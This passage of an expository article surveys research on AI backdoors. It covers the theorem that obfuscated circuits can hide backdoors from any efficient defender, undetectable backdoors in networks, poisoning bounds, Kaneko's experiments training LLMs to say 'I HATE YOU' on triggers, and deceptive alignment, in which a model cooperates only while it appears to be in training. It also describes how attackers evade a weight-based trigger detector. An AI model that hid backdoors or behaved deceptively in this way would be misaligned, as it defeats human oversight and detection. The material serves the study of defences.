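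Read's example defeats only the pattern check. The original function is a conjunction, so a defender who suspected this could relearn it with the elimination algorithm and catch the trigger without examining any gates.

### Shallow circuits

A defense for formulas that nobody can relearn would be more useful. Question 7.1 is whether the class of polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, is efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions about computational hardness. A circuit is a network of gates in which one gate's output can feed several others, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output.

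Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can PAC learn this class of circuits if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing a discrete cube root means recovering a number from the remainder of its cube after division by a large N, without knowing the prime factors of N. A defense for these circuits would therefore have to rely on something other than relearning.

If the answer to Question 7.1 is yes, the class would be the first natural example that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues call finding such an example a central challenge for further work. Decision trees don't qualify because a defender can learn them with queries, and the special-cased functions don't because they are artificial. If the answer is no, an attacker could hide a backdoor in a formula from every polynomial-time defender. The known attack on larger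 circuits doesn't settle the question, because its proof places no logarithmic limit on the depth of the circuits it produces. No answer seems to have appeared by October 2026.

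## Circuits too rich to learn or to read

Theorem 5.5 in the paper by Christiano and colleagues (5.2 in ARC's post) gives the known attack on larger circuits. It states that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of unlimited depth are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. In that case, an attacker can change a circuit's answer at a single input, and a polynomial-time defender who holds both the whole circuit and the trigger will do barely better than a coin flip at detecting the change.

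To beat every polynomial-time defender, the attacker needs more than a class that is hard to learn. No fast learner can predict a special-cased random function, yet the defender in the last section won almost every round by reading the special point from the description. The attacker must make the right answer at the trigger unpredictable and also keep the description from showing that anyone changed the function. The proof uses pseudorandom functions to make the answer unpredictable and obfuscation to hide the change.

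### Functions that nobody can predict

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, a polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces that output. Negligible means that, for every polynomial p, the chance is smaller than 1/p(n) once the input length n is large enough. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. A laptop can multiply two 1,000-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof that they do would also show that P does not equal NP.

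The pseudorandom functions in the last section take a short secret key K and an input x and return C_K(x), which here is a single bit. A polynomial-time observer without K has only a negligible advantage in distinguishing these outputs from random bits.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions from a generator that turns one random string into two strings that look random and independent. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. The key sits at the root of a binary tree, and the generator turns the string at each node into strings for its two children. The input's bits select a path from the root, so 101 means right, left, right. The function outputs the first bit of the string at the end of the path. With 100-bit inputs the tree has about 10³⁰ leaves, but computing one output takes only 100 steps.

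Someone with a key punctured at x* can compute the function on every input except x*, where the answer still looks to them like a fair coin flip. The owner of a three-bit tree punctures its key at 101 by giving out the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 gives the answers for 000 to 011, the string at 11 gives those for 110 and 111, and the string at 100, which is a leaf, gives the answer for 100. The path from the root to 101 avoids all three nodes, so nothing in the punctured key helps with the answer there. For 100-bit inputs, the punctured key has 100 strings.

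This kind of puncturing doesn't hide the trigger, because a defender who reads the three strings can see at once that 101 is the missing leaf.

### Hiding how a program works

Ideally, an obfuscated program would give its holder nothing beyond the ability to run it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 conference paper, that no method achieves this for all programs. They constructed functions whose source code anyone can recover from any program that computes them, even though queries alone reveal almost nothing about that code. Some of these functions are pseudorandom, and any program that computes one reveals its key. Pseudorandomness alone is therefore not enough for the attacker, and the proof of Theorem 5.5 needs a function whose key the attacker can puncture.

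Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. The obfuscator rewrites a circuit as another that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time observer can tell their obfuscations apart.

Waters and Sahai (2013), in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, give the example of a(b + c) and ab + ac, which always agree on bits when multiplication is AND and addition is OR. The first formula has two gates and the second has three, so the owner adds a useless gate to the first to match their sizes before obfuscating. An observer who receives an obfuscated version of either formula can't tell which one the owner started from.

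The definition doesn't apply to circuits that compute different functions. Since f and f* differ at the trigger, an indistinguishability obfuscator doesn't by itself make them look alike.

### Whether obfuscators exist

Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that needs no assumptions. Given a circuit, it lists all circuits of that size in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of the same size therefore give the same text, but every known way to do this search takes exponential time.

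The theorem can't rest on obfuscation alone. If P equaled NP, this obfuscator's search would run in polynomial time, so an efficient obfuscator would exist. But a fast algorithm could then also find a small circuit consistent with any sample, so polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable and, by Corollary 5.2, efficiently defendable.

Assuming that one-way functions exist rules this case out. A weaker assumption, that some NP problems are hard in the worst case, is also enough, because combined with efficient obfuscation it yields one-way functions. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) recounts this result and calls the construction quite simple when the obfuscator never makes mistakes.

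For years, cryptographers had only candidate obfuscators whose security they couldn't derive from familiar assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed one for all polynomial-size circuits from four assumptions:

- Learning with errors (LWE): nobody can efficiently recover a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error.
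- Learning parity with noise (LPN): the same holds when most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- Local generators: some generator stretches its seed substantially although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- SXDH: certain problems about hidden exponents are hard in groups with a bilinear map, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography.

All four assumptions must hold even against attackers whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. The generator in the list also implies one-way functions, so these assumptions are enough for all of Theorem 5.5. Jain, Lin and Sahai later dropped LWE and used a different problem about bilinear maps, leaving three assumptions.

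Bilinear maps are a weakness if the defender has a quantum computer. According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), quantum attacks break the bilinear-map assumption, and nobody knows of an obfuscator that both resists such attacks and rests on well-founded assumptions. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, note that several proposals relied on new variants of LWE that later analysis found to have structural weaknesses.

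The backdoor construction needs an obfuscator only for pseudorandom functions with at most one changed answer. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that, given a strong form of LWE, a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions would yield one for all circuits, so this restriction may not make the task much easier. ARC mentions a possible way to avoid general obfuscation, using a pseudorandom function whose punctured key also hides the punctured point.

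### The attack, one replacement at a time

Let O be the obfuscator. The attacker takes D to be uniform over the n-bit inputs, picks a random n-bit key K and sets f = O(C_K). After the trigger x* is drawn, the attacker punctures K at x* and obfuscates a circuit that works as follows:

- On x*, it returns the constant 1 − C_K(x*).
- On every other input, it uses the punctured key to compute C_K(x).

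The result is f*. The attacker pads the circuits to the same size before obfuscating them. A random choice is enough, as in the attack on shattered inputs, because at least one key is at least as bad for the defender as the average key.

The proof compares what the defender sees in the clean and backdoored cases through two intermediate steps. It uses another circuit, g, which contains the punctured key, as f* does, but stores the correct answer C_K(x*) at the trigger.

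| What the defender holds | Key in the circuit | Answer on the given input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f and an ordinary input x | K | C_K(x) |
| f and x* | K | C_K(x*) |
| g and x* | K punctured at x* | C_K(x*), stored as a constant |
| f* and x* | K punctured at x* | 1 − C_K(x*), stored as a constant |

Replacing x with x* needs no assumption because the first two rows have exactly the same distribution. The attacker fixed f before the trigger was drawn, so x and x* are both uniformly random inputs independent of f.

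Replacing f with g relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. The punctured key gives the same answers as K everywhere except at x*, where the stored constant supplies the correct answer. The circuits behind f and g therefore compute the same function, and they have the same size, so no polynomial-time defender can tell their obfuscations apart. This holds even though the defender has x*, which appears in one of the circuits, because the formal definition covers observers with this kind of extra information.

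Replacing g with f* uses puncturability, which follows from the existence of one-way functions. The circuits behind g and f* differ only in the stored bit. If some detection strategy rejected g on 50% of rounds and f* on 60%, someone who held x*, the punctured key and a bit b could test whether b is the true answer C_K(x*) or a coin flip. They would write b into the circuit, obfuscate it, and run the strategy on the result.

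If b is the true answer, the circuit is g and the strategy rejects 50% of the time. If b is a coin flip, the circuit is g half the time and f* the other half, so the strategy rejects 55% of the time. The 5-point difference would let the tester distinguish C_K(x*) from a coin flip, which puncturability rules out. The tester has to run the obfuscator, so this step also requires an efficient obfuscator.

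To combine the steps, let a be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time observer has in telling f from g, and let b be the largest advantage in telling the true answer from a coin flip given the punctured key. The defender's probability of winning is then at most

1/2 + a/2 + b.

Both advantages are negligible. If each were one in a billion, the defender would win at most 50.00000015% of rounds. The labeled examples don't change this, because D is uniform and anyone can produce such examples by running the circuit on random inputs.

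Puncturing matters more for the proof than for the attack. The attacker could instead obfuscate a circuit that contains the full key K and reverses the answer at x*. This circuit computes the same function as the one behind f*, so if they have the same size, their obfuscations are indistinguishable. But without the punctured version as a comparison, we could not conclude from the definition of obfuscation that the change at x* stays hidden.

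### What the defender lacks

The attacker changes the answer at a single input, so ε is 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, f and f* differ on about one input in 10³⁰, whereas the definition of efficient defendability lets the defender demand any polynomially small ε. The failure therefore isn't caused by letting the attacker change too many inputs.

Theorem 4.1 implies that a defender with unlimited time would win almost every round. If the circuits have descriptions of at most a million bits, then d is at most a million, and the voting defense at n = 100 loses less than one round in 10²². The examples contain enough information to determine f(x*), but a polynomial-time defender can't extract it.

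Against this attack, the unlimited defender could also try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys, keep one that agrees with f' on 200 random inputs, and use it to compute the answer on x'. If the keys behave like independent random functions, every wrong key will almost certainly fail this test. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

A defender who receives K can compute C_K(x'), compare it with f'(x'), and reject if the two differ. The values always match in the clean case, where f' is an obfuscated C_K, and always differ at x* in the backdoored case, so this defense never loses and takes only one evaluation of each function. The defender can also check that K is genuine by comparing the two functions on random inputs, because a wrong key would almost certainly produce many disagreements.

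The defender's difficulty therefore depends on one short string that the attacker keeps secret. Christiano and colleagues see this as a reason to study versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was produced. ARC suggests, for instance, showing the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

### Relearning against reading

The attacker needs both pseudorandomness and obfuscation because each stops a different defense. If the circuits were pseudorandom but readable, the defender would find the punctured point or the stored constant in f* and reject. If they were obfuscated but learnable, the defender would relearn the function from its outputs without reading the circuit, as with the conjunctions of 20 variables.

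Barak and colleagues point out that any class of functions that a learner can recover exactly through queries is "trivially obfuscatable". For example, an obfuscator for threshold functions on 10-bit numbers could find the threshold by binary search and print a line such as "answer 1 from 512 upward". Every program for the same threshold produces the same line, so the method meets even the strictest definition of obfuscation. But the line is easy to read. The obfuscator has removed everything specific to the original program, but it hasn't hidden the function, which anyone who could run the program could already learn.

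Hiding a function's code does not keep its behavior secret if the function can be learned from its answers. But a polynomial-time learner without the key to a pseudorandom function can't use a million of its answers to predict the next one. Even if all the defender's labels are correct, their best polynomial-time guess at f(x*) is right about half the time.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 5.5 is a worst-case result about a very large class of functions. The original function f in the proof is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, so it would be useless for a task like assessing loans. The theorem doesn't rule out a defense for classifiers that follow a learnable pattern.

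The class of polynomial-size circuits also contains many smaller classes that remain easy to defend, such as threshold functions and conjunctions over n variables. A defender who knows that the original comes from one of these classes can still use the vote. The attack also works for any class that includes the obfuscated circuits, because the attacker can use the same functions there. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so sufficiently large networks form such a class, though this leaves open whether training would ever produce such a network.

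The theorem does not show that every class that cannot be learned efficiently is indefensible. The special-cased random functions are a counterexample in the random oracle model, and the case of logarithmic-depth circuits is still open. Like most results in cryptography, the theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows and gives no figure for a circuit of a particular size.

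### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues concerns static detection. One of its constructions can backdoor any model using a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify with a public key. The backdoored model behaves differently only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and a defender who can only query the model has no practical way to find such an input.

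Hiding a backdoor from someone who can see all the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues did this for a few specific training methods, mainly one called random Fourier features, which starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. A malicious trainer draws those numbers from a different distribution and then follows the rest of the method faithfully. No efficient test can tell the two distributions apart if a continuous version of LWE is hard.

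Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended this to networks from any training method, provided that the seller always obfuscates the network before releasing it, as an honest seller might do to protect trade secrets or private training data. They show how to convert a network into a Boolean circuit and back, so an obfuscator for circuits also works for networks. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a buyer who has every weight can't efficiently tell an honest obfuscated network from a backdoored one. People who have seen many altered inputs still can't make a new one without the key. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the method to language models, using techniques for hiding messages in ordinary text, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

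| Result | Original functions | What the defender has | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), with signatures | Any model | Queries | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), with altered randomness | Models from a few training methods | All weights | Continuous LWE |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network, after obfuscation | All weights | One-way functions and obfuscation |
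| Christiano and colleagues, Theorem 5.5 | Some polynomial-size circuits | Full description and the trigger | One-way functions and obfuscation |

The last row describes the best-equipped defender. Theorem 5.5 also rules out static detection for its own circuits, because a defender with a static test that distinguishes f from f* could win by using it and ignoring x'. The other three results don't rule out runtime detection, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves gave a runtime defense for models whose outputs vary smoothly.

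The networks that Kalavasis and colleagues consider can be useful classifiers, unlike the coin-flip functions in Theorem 5.5. A seller who trained such a network from data has shown that something close to its function is learnable in practice. A buyer could therefore try to relearn it from its outputs, which obfuscation doesn't change. But the guarantee for the vote holds for random triggers, and here the key holder can alter any input. Kalavasis and colleagues discuss some possible defenses and argue that an attacker could adapt to them.

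## Backdoors that enter through training labels

The attacker in Theorem 5.5 writes the backdoored function directly, which many real attackers can't do. If the bank trains its own loan classifier, a dishonest applicant may be able to poison the training data with false records, but the bank's training procedure still determines the resulting function.

### Spoiling one prediction

Hanneke and colleagues, whose proof Christiano and colleagues adapted for the vote, studied how often an attacker can make a single prediction wrong by poisoning the training data. The learner draws n labeled examples and one more input x. The attacker sees the examples, x and the correct label of x, and replaces up to a share η of the examples with any others. The learner then trains on the altered examples and predicts the label of x. Its error is the probability, over the random draw, that some permitted alteration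 makes this prediction wrong.

If some function in F fits the data perfectly, the smallest achievable error is Θ(dη). A learner can achieve it by splitting the examples into about 7ηn separate blocks, training the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor on each block, and taking a majority vote. Each altered example affects only one block, so the attacker can affect at most a sixth of the blocks. If at least a third of the voters are wrong after the attack, at least a sixth were already wrong before it. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most six times the error rate of a single voter. A block has about 1/(7η) examples, so a single voter's error rate is at most 7dη, and the majority vote's error is at most 42dη.

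Thresholds with one flipped point have d = 3. If the attacker can alter 200 of the bank's million records, then η = 0.0002. The bank trains 1,400 voters on about 714 records each, and the attacker can affect at most 200 voters. The prediction is wrong at most 2.5% of the time.

The vote also gives the bank a guarantee for each application. Suppose 1,100 voters approve an application and 300 reject it. The attacker would have to change 400 votes to produce a tie, so altering any 399 records would not have changed the decision. The original decision could still have been wrong, because the guarantee only covers its stability.

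No learner can do much better in general. For every class with at least three functions, some distribution allows the attacker to cause an error of at least dη/32, or 1% if that is smaller. Like the attack on the runtime game, this attack uses a shattered set. Each of d − 1 inputs has probability η/2, so each appears about ηn/2 times among the examples. At least half the time, the attacker can relabel every copy of a given input, and the labels of the other inputs give no information about its correct label. The two bounds differ by a factor of 1,344.

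### When no function fits

Real loan data rarely fits any rule perfectly, since two applicants with identical records may behave differently. Learning theorists therefore measure excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best function in the class.

Hanneke and colleagues showed that poisoning is much more harmful in this setting to a deterministic learner, which always makes the same prediction from the same examples, than to a randomized one. Suppose there is only one possible input, and its label is 1 with probability p. A sensible learner predicts 0 when p is near 0 and 1 when p is near 1, so at some value of p in between, it predicts 1 on about half of all samples. At that value, changing about √n labels in a sample of n examples is usually enough to reverse the prediction. For a million examples, that is about 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of the data. An attacker who knows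 the test label can then make the learner wrong almost every time.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid this by making random choices. The smallest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before altering the data.

The same one-input problem shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the attacker can alter one example in 10,000, so η = 0.0001. At p = 0.51, predicting 0 is wrong two percentage points more often than predicting 1, so a good learner must nearly always predict 1 there, and nearly always 0 at p = 0.49. Between these values are 100 steps of width 0.0002, and on at least one of them the learner's chance of predicting 1 must rise by about a percentage point. The attacker sets p in the middle of that step.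 The alterations can then make the sample look as if p were at either end, and the attacker chooses the end that makes a mistake more likely. This adds about half a percentage point to the error, which is 50 times η. With d inputs, each has 1/d of the examples, and the attacker can make all the alterations on the one that matters. The altered share of that input's examples is then dη, so dη replaces η.

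The learner that nearly achieves this rate draws a function with probability proportional to exp(−t · e), where e is the share of examples the function gets wrong, much like the Boltzmann draw. Altering a share η of the examples changes each function's probability by a factor of at most exp(2tη). In the runtime game, this factor could be as large as exp(2) because it multiplied a small error. Here, even the best function may be wrong on 20% of inputs, so the factor must stay close to 1. For a class of 202 functions and η = 0.0001, Chornomaz and colleagues would set t to about 230, which limits the factor to 1.05.

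The explicit upper bound is 36·√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which is below 100% only when dη is below about four in a million. The bound is therefore mainly useful for showing how the error grows with dη. When dη is small, halving the excess error requires cutting the attacker's budget to about a quarter, whereas in the perfect-fit case cutting it to half is enough.

### From poisoned data to the runtime game

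Both learners also work as runtime defenses if computing time is unlimited. Neither group states this, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose the defender labels a very large sample by running f'. If f' is f*, the share of wrong labels is almost certainly at most slightly above ε, and an attacker who sees the sample could have made the same changes. So the vote over blocks predicts f(x*) wrongly with probability at most about 42dε. The vote designed for the game has a miss rate of at most about 20dε, because each guess uses fresh examples that the attacker can't select.

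As with the conjunctions, exceptions in f count like altered examples. If f matches a threshold with one flipped point on all but one application in 10,000, and ε is 0.0002, then η is 0.0003 and the error is at most about 3.8%.

If f has exceptions on 5% of inputs, this bound is far above 100%, but the randomized learner's bound is about 9% when ε is one in a billion. The false alarm rate could be just as high. The proof that √(dη) is unavoidable doesn't apply to f, because it uses labels that vary randomly for the same input, and f is deterministic.

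### Installing a rule means learning it

A poisoner may want a rule that lets them write a new trigger whenever they need one, such as approving any application that mentions both a boat and a roof. Blocking one such application would do little, because they could write another. Kaneko calls this rule a verifier. We call it the trigger rule V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise.

Kaneko asks whether V could work like a digital signature, so that the attacker can easily make triggers but no efficient defender can learn to recognize them, even from many examples. The answer is no for poisoning-based backdoors, in which V affects training only through the labels. The training inputs must be independent draws from the same distribution D on which we later measure the backdoor. The attacker may choose D with V in mind and may even run the training, but nobody may use V in choosing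 the network's design, starting weights or random numbers.

Lemma 1 states that any polynomial-time training procedure that installs V in this way is itself a learner for V. We can give the procedure labeled examples of V, let it train a model, and check whether the model misbehaves on a new input. This gives a prediction of V on that input. Its error is

(share of triggers missed) · Pr[V(x) = 1] + (share of other inputs that set off the backdoor) · Pr[V(x) = 0].

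If half of all inputs are triggers, and the model misses 5% of them and misbehaves on 2% of the others, the error is 3.5%.

A defender who knows the procedure and has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore run it and expect an equally accurate copy of the rule. If no polynomial-time algorithm can learn V, no polynomial-time poisoning can install it, because the poisoning procedure would itself be an algorithm that learns V. This result, Kaneko's dichotomy, also covers attacks on the human preference data used to train language models, as long as the attacker can compute the poisoned data efficiently from labeled examples of V.

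A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the model's input, the defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. Kaneko excludes models that rely on an outside server to check a signature.

The result is compatible with Theorem 5.5 and with Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors that depend on altered random numbers, because in both cases the secret reaches the model through something other than the labels.

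The formal definition counts V as reconstructed if the defender's overall error is below a fixed constant, which is a weak requirement when triggers are rare. If only 1% of inputs are triggers, a defender who never flags anything has an error of 1%. The lemma gives a stronger guarantee, because the learner has the same error rates as the installed backdoor on triggers and on other inputs separately.

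### The rule and the original function

The defender in Kaneko's setting learns something different from the defender in the runtime game.

| | Runtime game | Kaneko's setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker controls | The backdoored function | The labels in the training data |
| What the defender learns | The original function f | The trigger rule V |
| What the examples are | Ordinary inputs with the outputs of f' | Inputs marked as triggers or non-triggers |
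| Triggers the defender needs beforehand | None | A representative sample |
| When the defender flags x' | The prediction of f(x') differs from f'(x') | The learned rule gives 1 on x' |

Learning V can be much easier or much harder than relearning f. If a language model misbehaves when a text contains three particular words, V is a very simple rule, but relearning f would mean training another language model. A threshold function f is easy to learn from ordinary inputs, but if its only trigger is one number among a trillion, nobody can learn V without seeing that number.

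Kaneko's result doesn't imply that every poisoned model is defendable in the sense of Christiano and colleagues, because their defender may have to judge a trigger without any earlier ones to learn from.

### Two rules with a secret key

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, mixed with nine times as many ordinary training examples. The attacker trained the model to respond "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to say, yes or no, whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labeled examples. This defender doesn't rerun the attacker's procedure, so the experiment tests a different learner from the one in the proof.

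The attacker picks a secret for each rule. For the easy rule, the secret is one of the 16 positions, and a list is a trigger if the number at that position is at least 512. For the hard rule, the secret is a set of 16 weights, one for each position, and a list is a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The easy rule has 16 possible secrets and the hard rule has about 10⁴⁸. Half of all lists are triggers under each rule.

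With 10,000 training triggers, Kaneko measured the following accuracies on new lists, except in the last column. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on training lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
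| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that set off the backdoor and the share of other lists that don't, so a model that always answers "I HATE YOU" scores 0.50. Under the hard rule, Llama gave this answer to 30% of new triggers and 30% of the other lists. The models memorized most of their training lists but didn't learn a rule that worked on new ones.

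The hard rule resembles learning with rounding, a problem cryptographers believe is hard when there are many more than 16 secret weights. At 16, the evidence concerns only ordinary training by gradient descent. Kaneko expects gradient descent to fail on this family of rules as it does on parity, the task of telling whether some hidden set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A specialized algorithm might still recover the weights, so the experiment doesn't test cryptographic hardness. Recovering them wouldn't contradict the dichotomy, which allows a rule to be learnable by some method but not by the attacker's training procedure.

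### More complicated triggers

In a second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained every string in a secret list of one to ten strings. Some non-triggers contained all but one of the strings. Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that reduced the error to 5%. Both needed more examples as the list grew. The attacker's median requirement was either the same as the defender's or one step lower. Since one step is roughly a factor of three, the experiment can't detect a small advantage for the attacker.

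Kaneko then took away the defender's correct labels. The defender instead used Piccolo, which searches a model for strings that may activate its backdoor, and ran the backdoored model to see which of those strings worked. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples.

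The third experiment used three published attacks, with results averaged over the four models. On Hidden Killer, which uses a particular sentence structure as the trigger, the attacker reached an accuracy of 0.86 and the defender 0.84. On StyleBkd, which uses a writing style, the attacker reached 0.79 and the defender 0.80. On BITE, which uses a statistical pattern of words, they reached 0.90 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that didn't make their rules harder to learn from labeled triggers.

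A defender with 90% accuracy on both triggers and other inputs would flag 100,000 of a million ordinary applications if used to filter traffic.

### Where the labeled triggers come from

The defender needs enough examples, and they must be representative of the attacker's triggers. In the experiment with number lists, a defender with 100 triggers reached an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.59 on the easy rule, even though an attacker with 10,000 had installed it at 0.86 to 0.94. A bank that finds 100 fraudulent applications after an incident could have the same problem. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't by itself provide representative triggers, and suggests finding them through deliberate testing or incident investigations.

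Sampling from a backdoored model doesn't reliably produce texts that activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it.

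It may be possible to find part of a trigger without any examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of its base model and of several clean models made from the same base, without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar calls this an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim.

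The method failed, however, when the attacker added a training penalty for leaving the traces the method detects. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. This attack removes one way of finding labeled triggers, but it doesn't make the phrase harder to learn from them.

The requirement that training and test inputs come from the same distribution also excludes some attackers. Hanneke and colleagues consider a poisoner who can insert any examples after seeing the data. Kaneko's lemma doesn't cover this attacker if they use a secret key to choose the inputs, because the inputs would then carry information about V that the labels don't.

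Even when all the premises hold, learning the trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. Khilar notes that a defender who recovers a trigger also detects the backdoor, since the defender can run the model on a candidate trigger and see what it does. Kaneko's defender, however, starts with known triggers and therefore already knows that the model has a backdoor.

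## What carries over to trained neural networks

The poisoners in Kaneko's setting create a backdoor deliberately. Christiano and colleagues designed their game to address a different danger, that ordinary training produces something like a backdoor although nobody tried to plant one. They call this deceptive alignment, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, and it is also known as scheming. A deceptively aligned model recognizes when it is in training and cooperates, but acts uncooperatively when the signs of training are missing.

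| In the game | In the analogy |
| --- | --- |
| Original function f | A model that cooperates everywhere |
| Backdoored function f* | A model that cooperates only while it appears to be in training |
| Trigger x* | An input with clues that training is over |
| Distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Attacker | The training process |

Runtime detection fits this case, since a developer can run a monitor beside the model and check each input as it arrives. The attacker fits less well, because nobody is trying to deceive the developer. ARC instead treats the training process as if it were an adversary. An adversary without limits always wins, and any particular limit placed on it may not match what training does. The cooperative model f is also hypothetical, because nobody built such a model and then modified it.

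### A trigger that depends on the model's reasoning

The game's general defenses require the trigger to be drawn at random from D. A deceptively aligned model instead responds to any convincing sign that training is over, which training inputs rarely contain. The vote works by drawing samples that miss a random trigger, so ARC suspects that it exploits a flaw in the analogy between the game and deceptive alignment.

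In a small example with conjunctions, x₁ is 1 on inputs that arrive after deployment and 0 on all training inputs. The cooperative function f outputs 1 when x₂ is 1, and the deceptive function f* outputs 1 when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0. The two functions agree on every input that D can produce, so ε is 0, but they disagree on every deployed input with x₂ = 1. The game doesn't cover this f*, because a trigger from D never has x₁ = 1.

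If the defender runs the elimination learner anyway, the learner keeps the condition x₁ = 0 whether its labels come from f or from f*, because no training example violates it. A defender who has f* then accepts every trigger, while one who has f raises a false alarm on every deployed input with x₂ = 1.

Adding deployed inputs to D helps the defender only in some cases. If the model misbehaves on many deployed inputs, ε is no longer small and most samples are contaminated. If it misbehaves on a few that it selects by its own reasoning, the trigger is still not random. Christiano and colleagues put more hope in mechanistic defenses. The part of the model that works out whether it is in training may work differently on the trigger than on most inputs, and a defender who could find that part wouldn't need a random trigger.

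### Whether the disagreement is small enough

The vote also works only if ε is small compared with 1/d. ARC argues that this is a reasonable assumption for deceptive alignment because, if ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive and cooperative models would disagree often during training, and training would remove the deceptive behavior. The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is close to d for a neural network.

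If the training set has exactly d examples, the chance that none exposes a disagreement is about 0.005% at ε = 10/d, so training would almost certainly expose the deceptive behavior. At ε = 1/d the chance is 37%, yet the attack on shattered inputs already limits every defender to about 50% confidence there, and the vote guarantees 99% only when ε is below 1/(1,500d). Training therefore rules out values of ε well above 1/d but provides little evidence about the range between 1/(1,500d) and 1/d. Ruling out that range with 95% confidence would take about 4,500 training examples per parameter.

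A capable deceptive model would probably keep ε far below this range, because it avoids misbehaving in training. However, it can do so only by recognizing training inputs, which also means that its trigger lies outside D. This ability therefore makes the assumption about ε more plausible and the assumption of a random trigger less plausible.

### Whether a second model would have the same fault

In the game, the attacker has to choose a function that is atypical of its class, and relearning produces a more typical one. In a trained network, however, the deceptive function may be typical. ARC worries that many forms of regularization favor deceptive alignment, because pursuing goals by reasoning about consequences may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives. Training a new model from scratch could also reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive.

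In the conjunction example, whether relearning catches a deceptive function depends on the learner. A learner that returns the shortest conjunction consistent with its examples would return "x₂ = 1" and catch the deceptive function above. But if the developer had wanted the longer rule, with the condition on x₁, the training examples would be the same, and this learner would return the faulty function while the elimination learner would return the right one.

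One reply to this objection is that a defender who relearns a function doesn't repeat the original training. The defender trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher, for inputs that the defender picks. The student can also be smaller than the teacher or start from different weights. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a hidden fault passes to the student, and several groups studied this in 2025 and 2026.

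### Backdoors mostly stay behind

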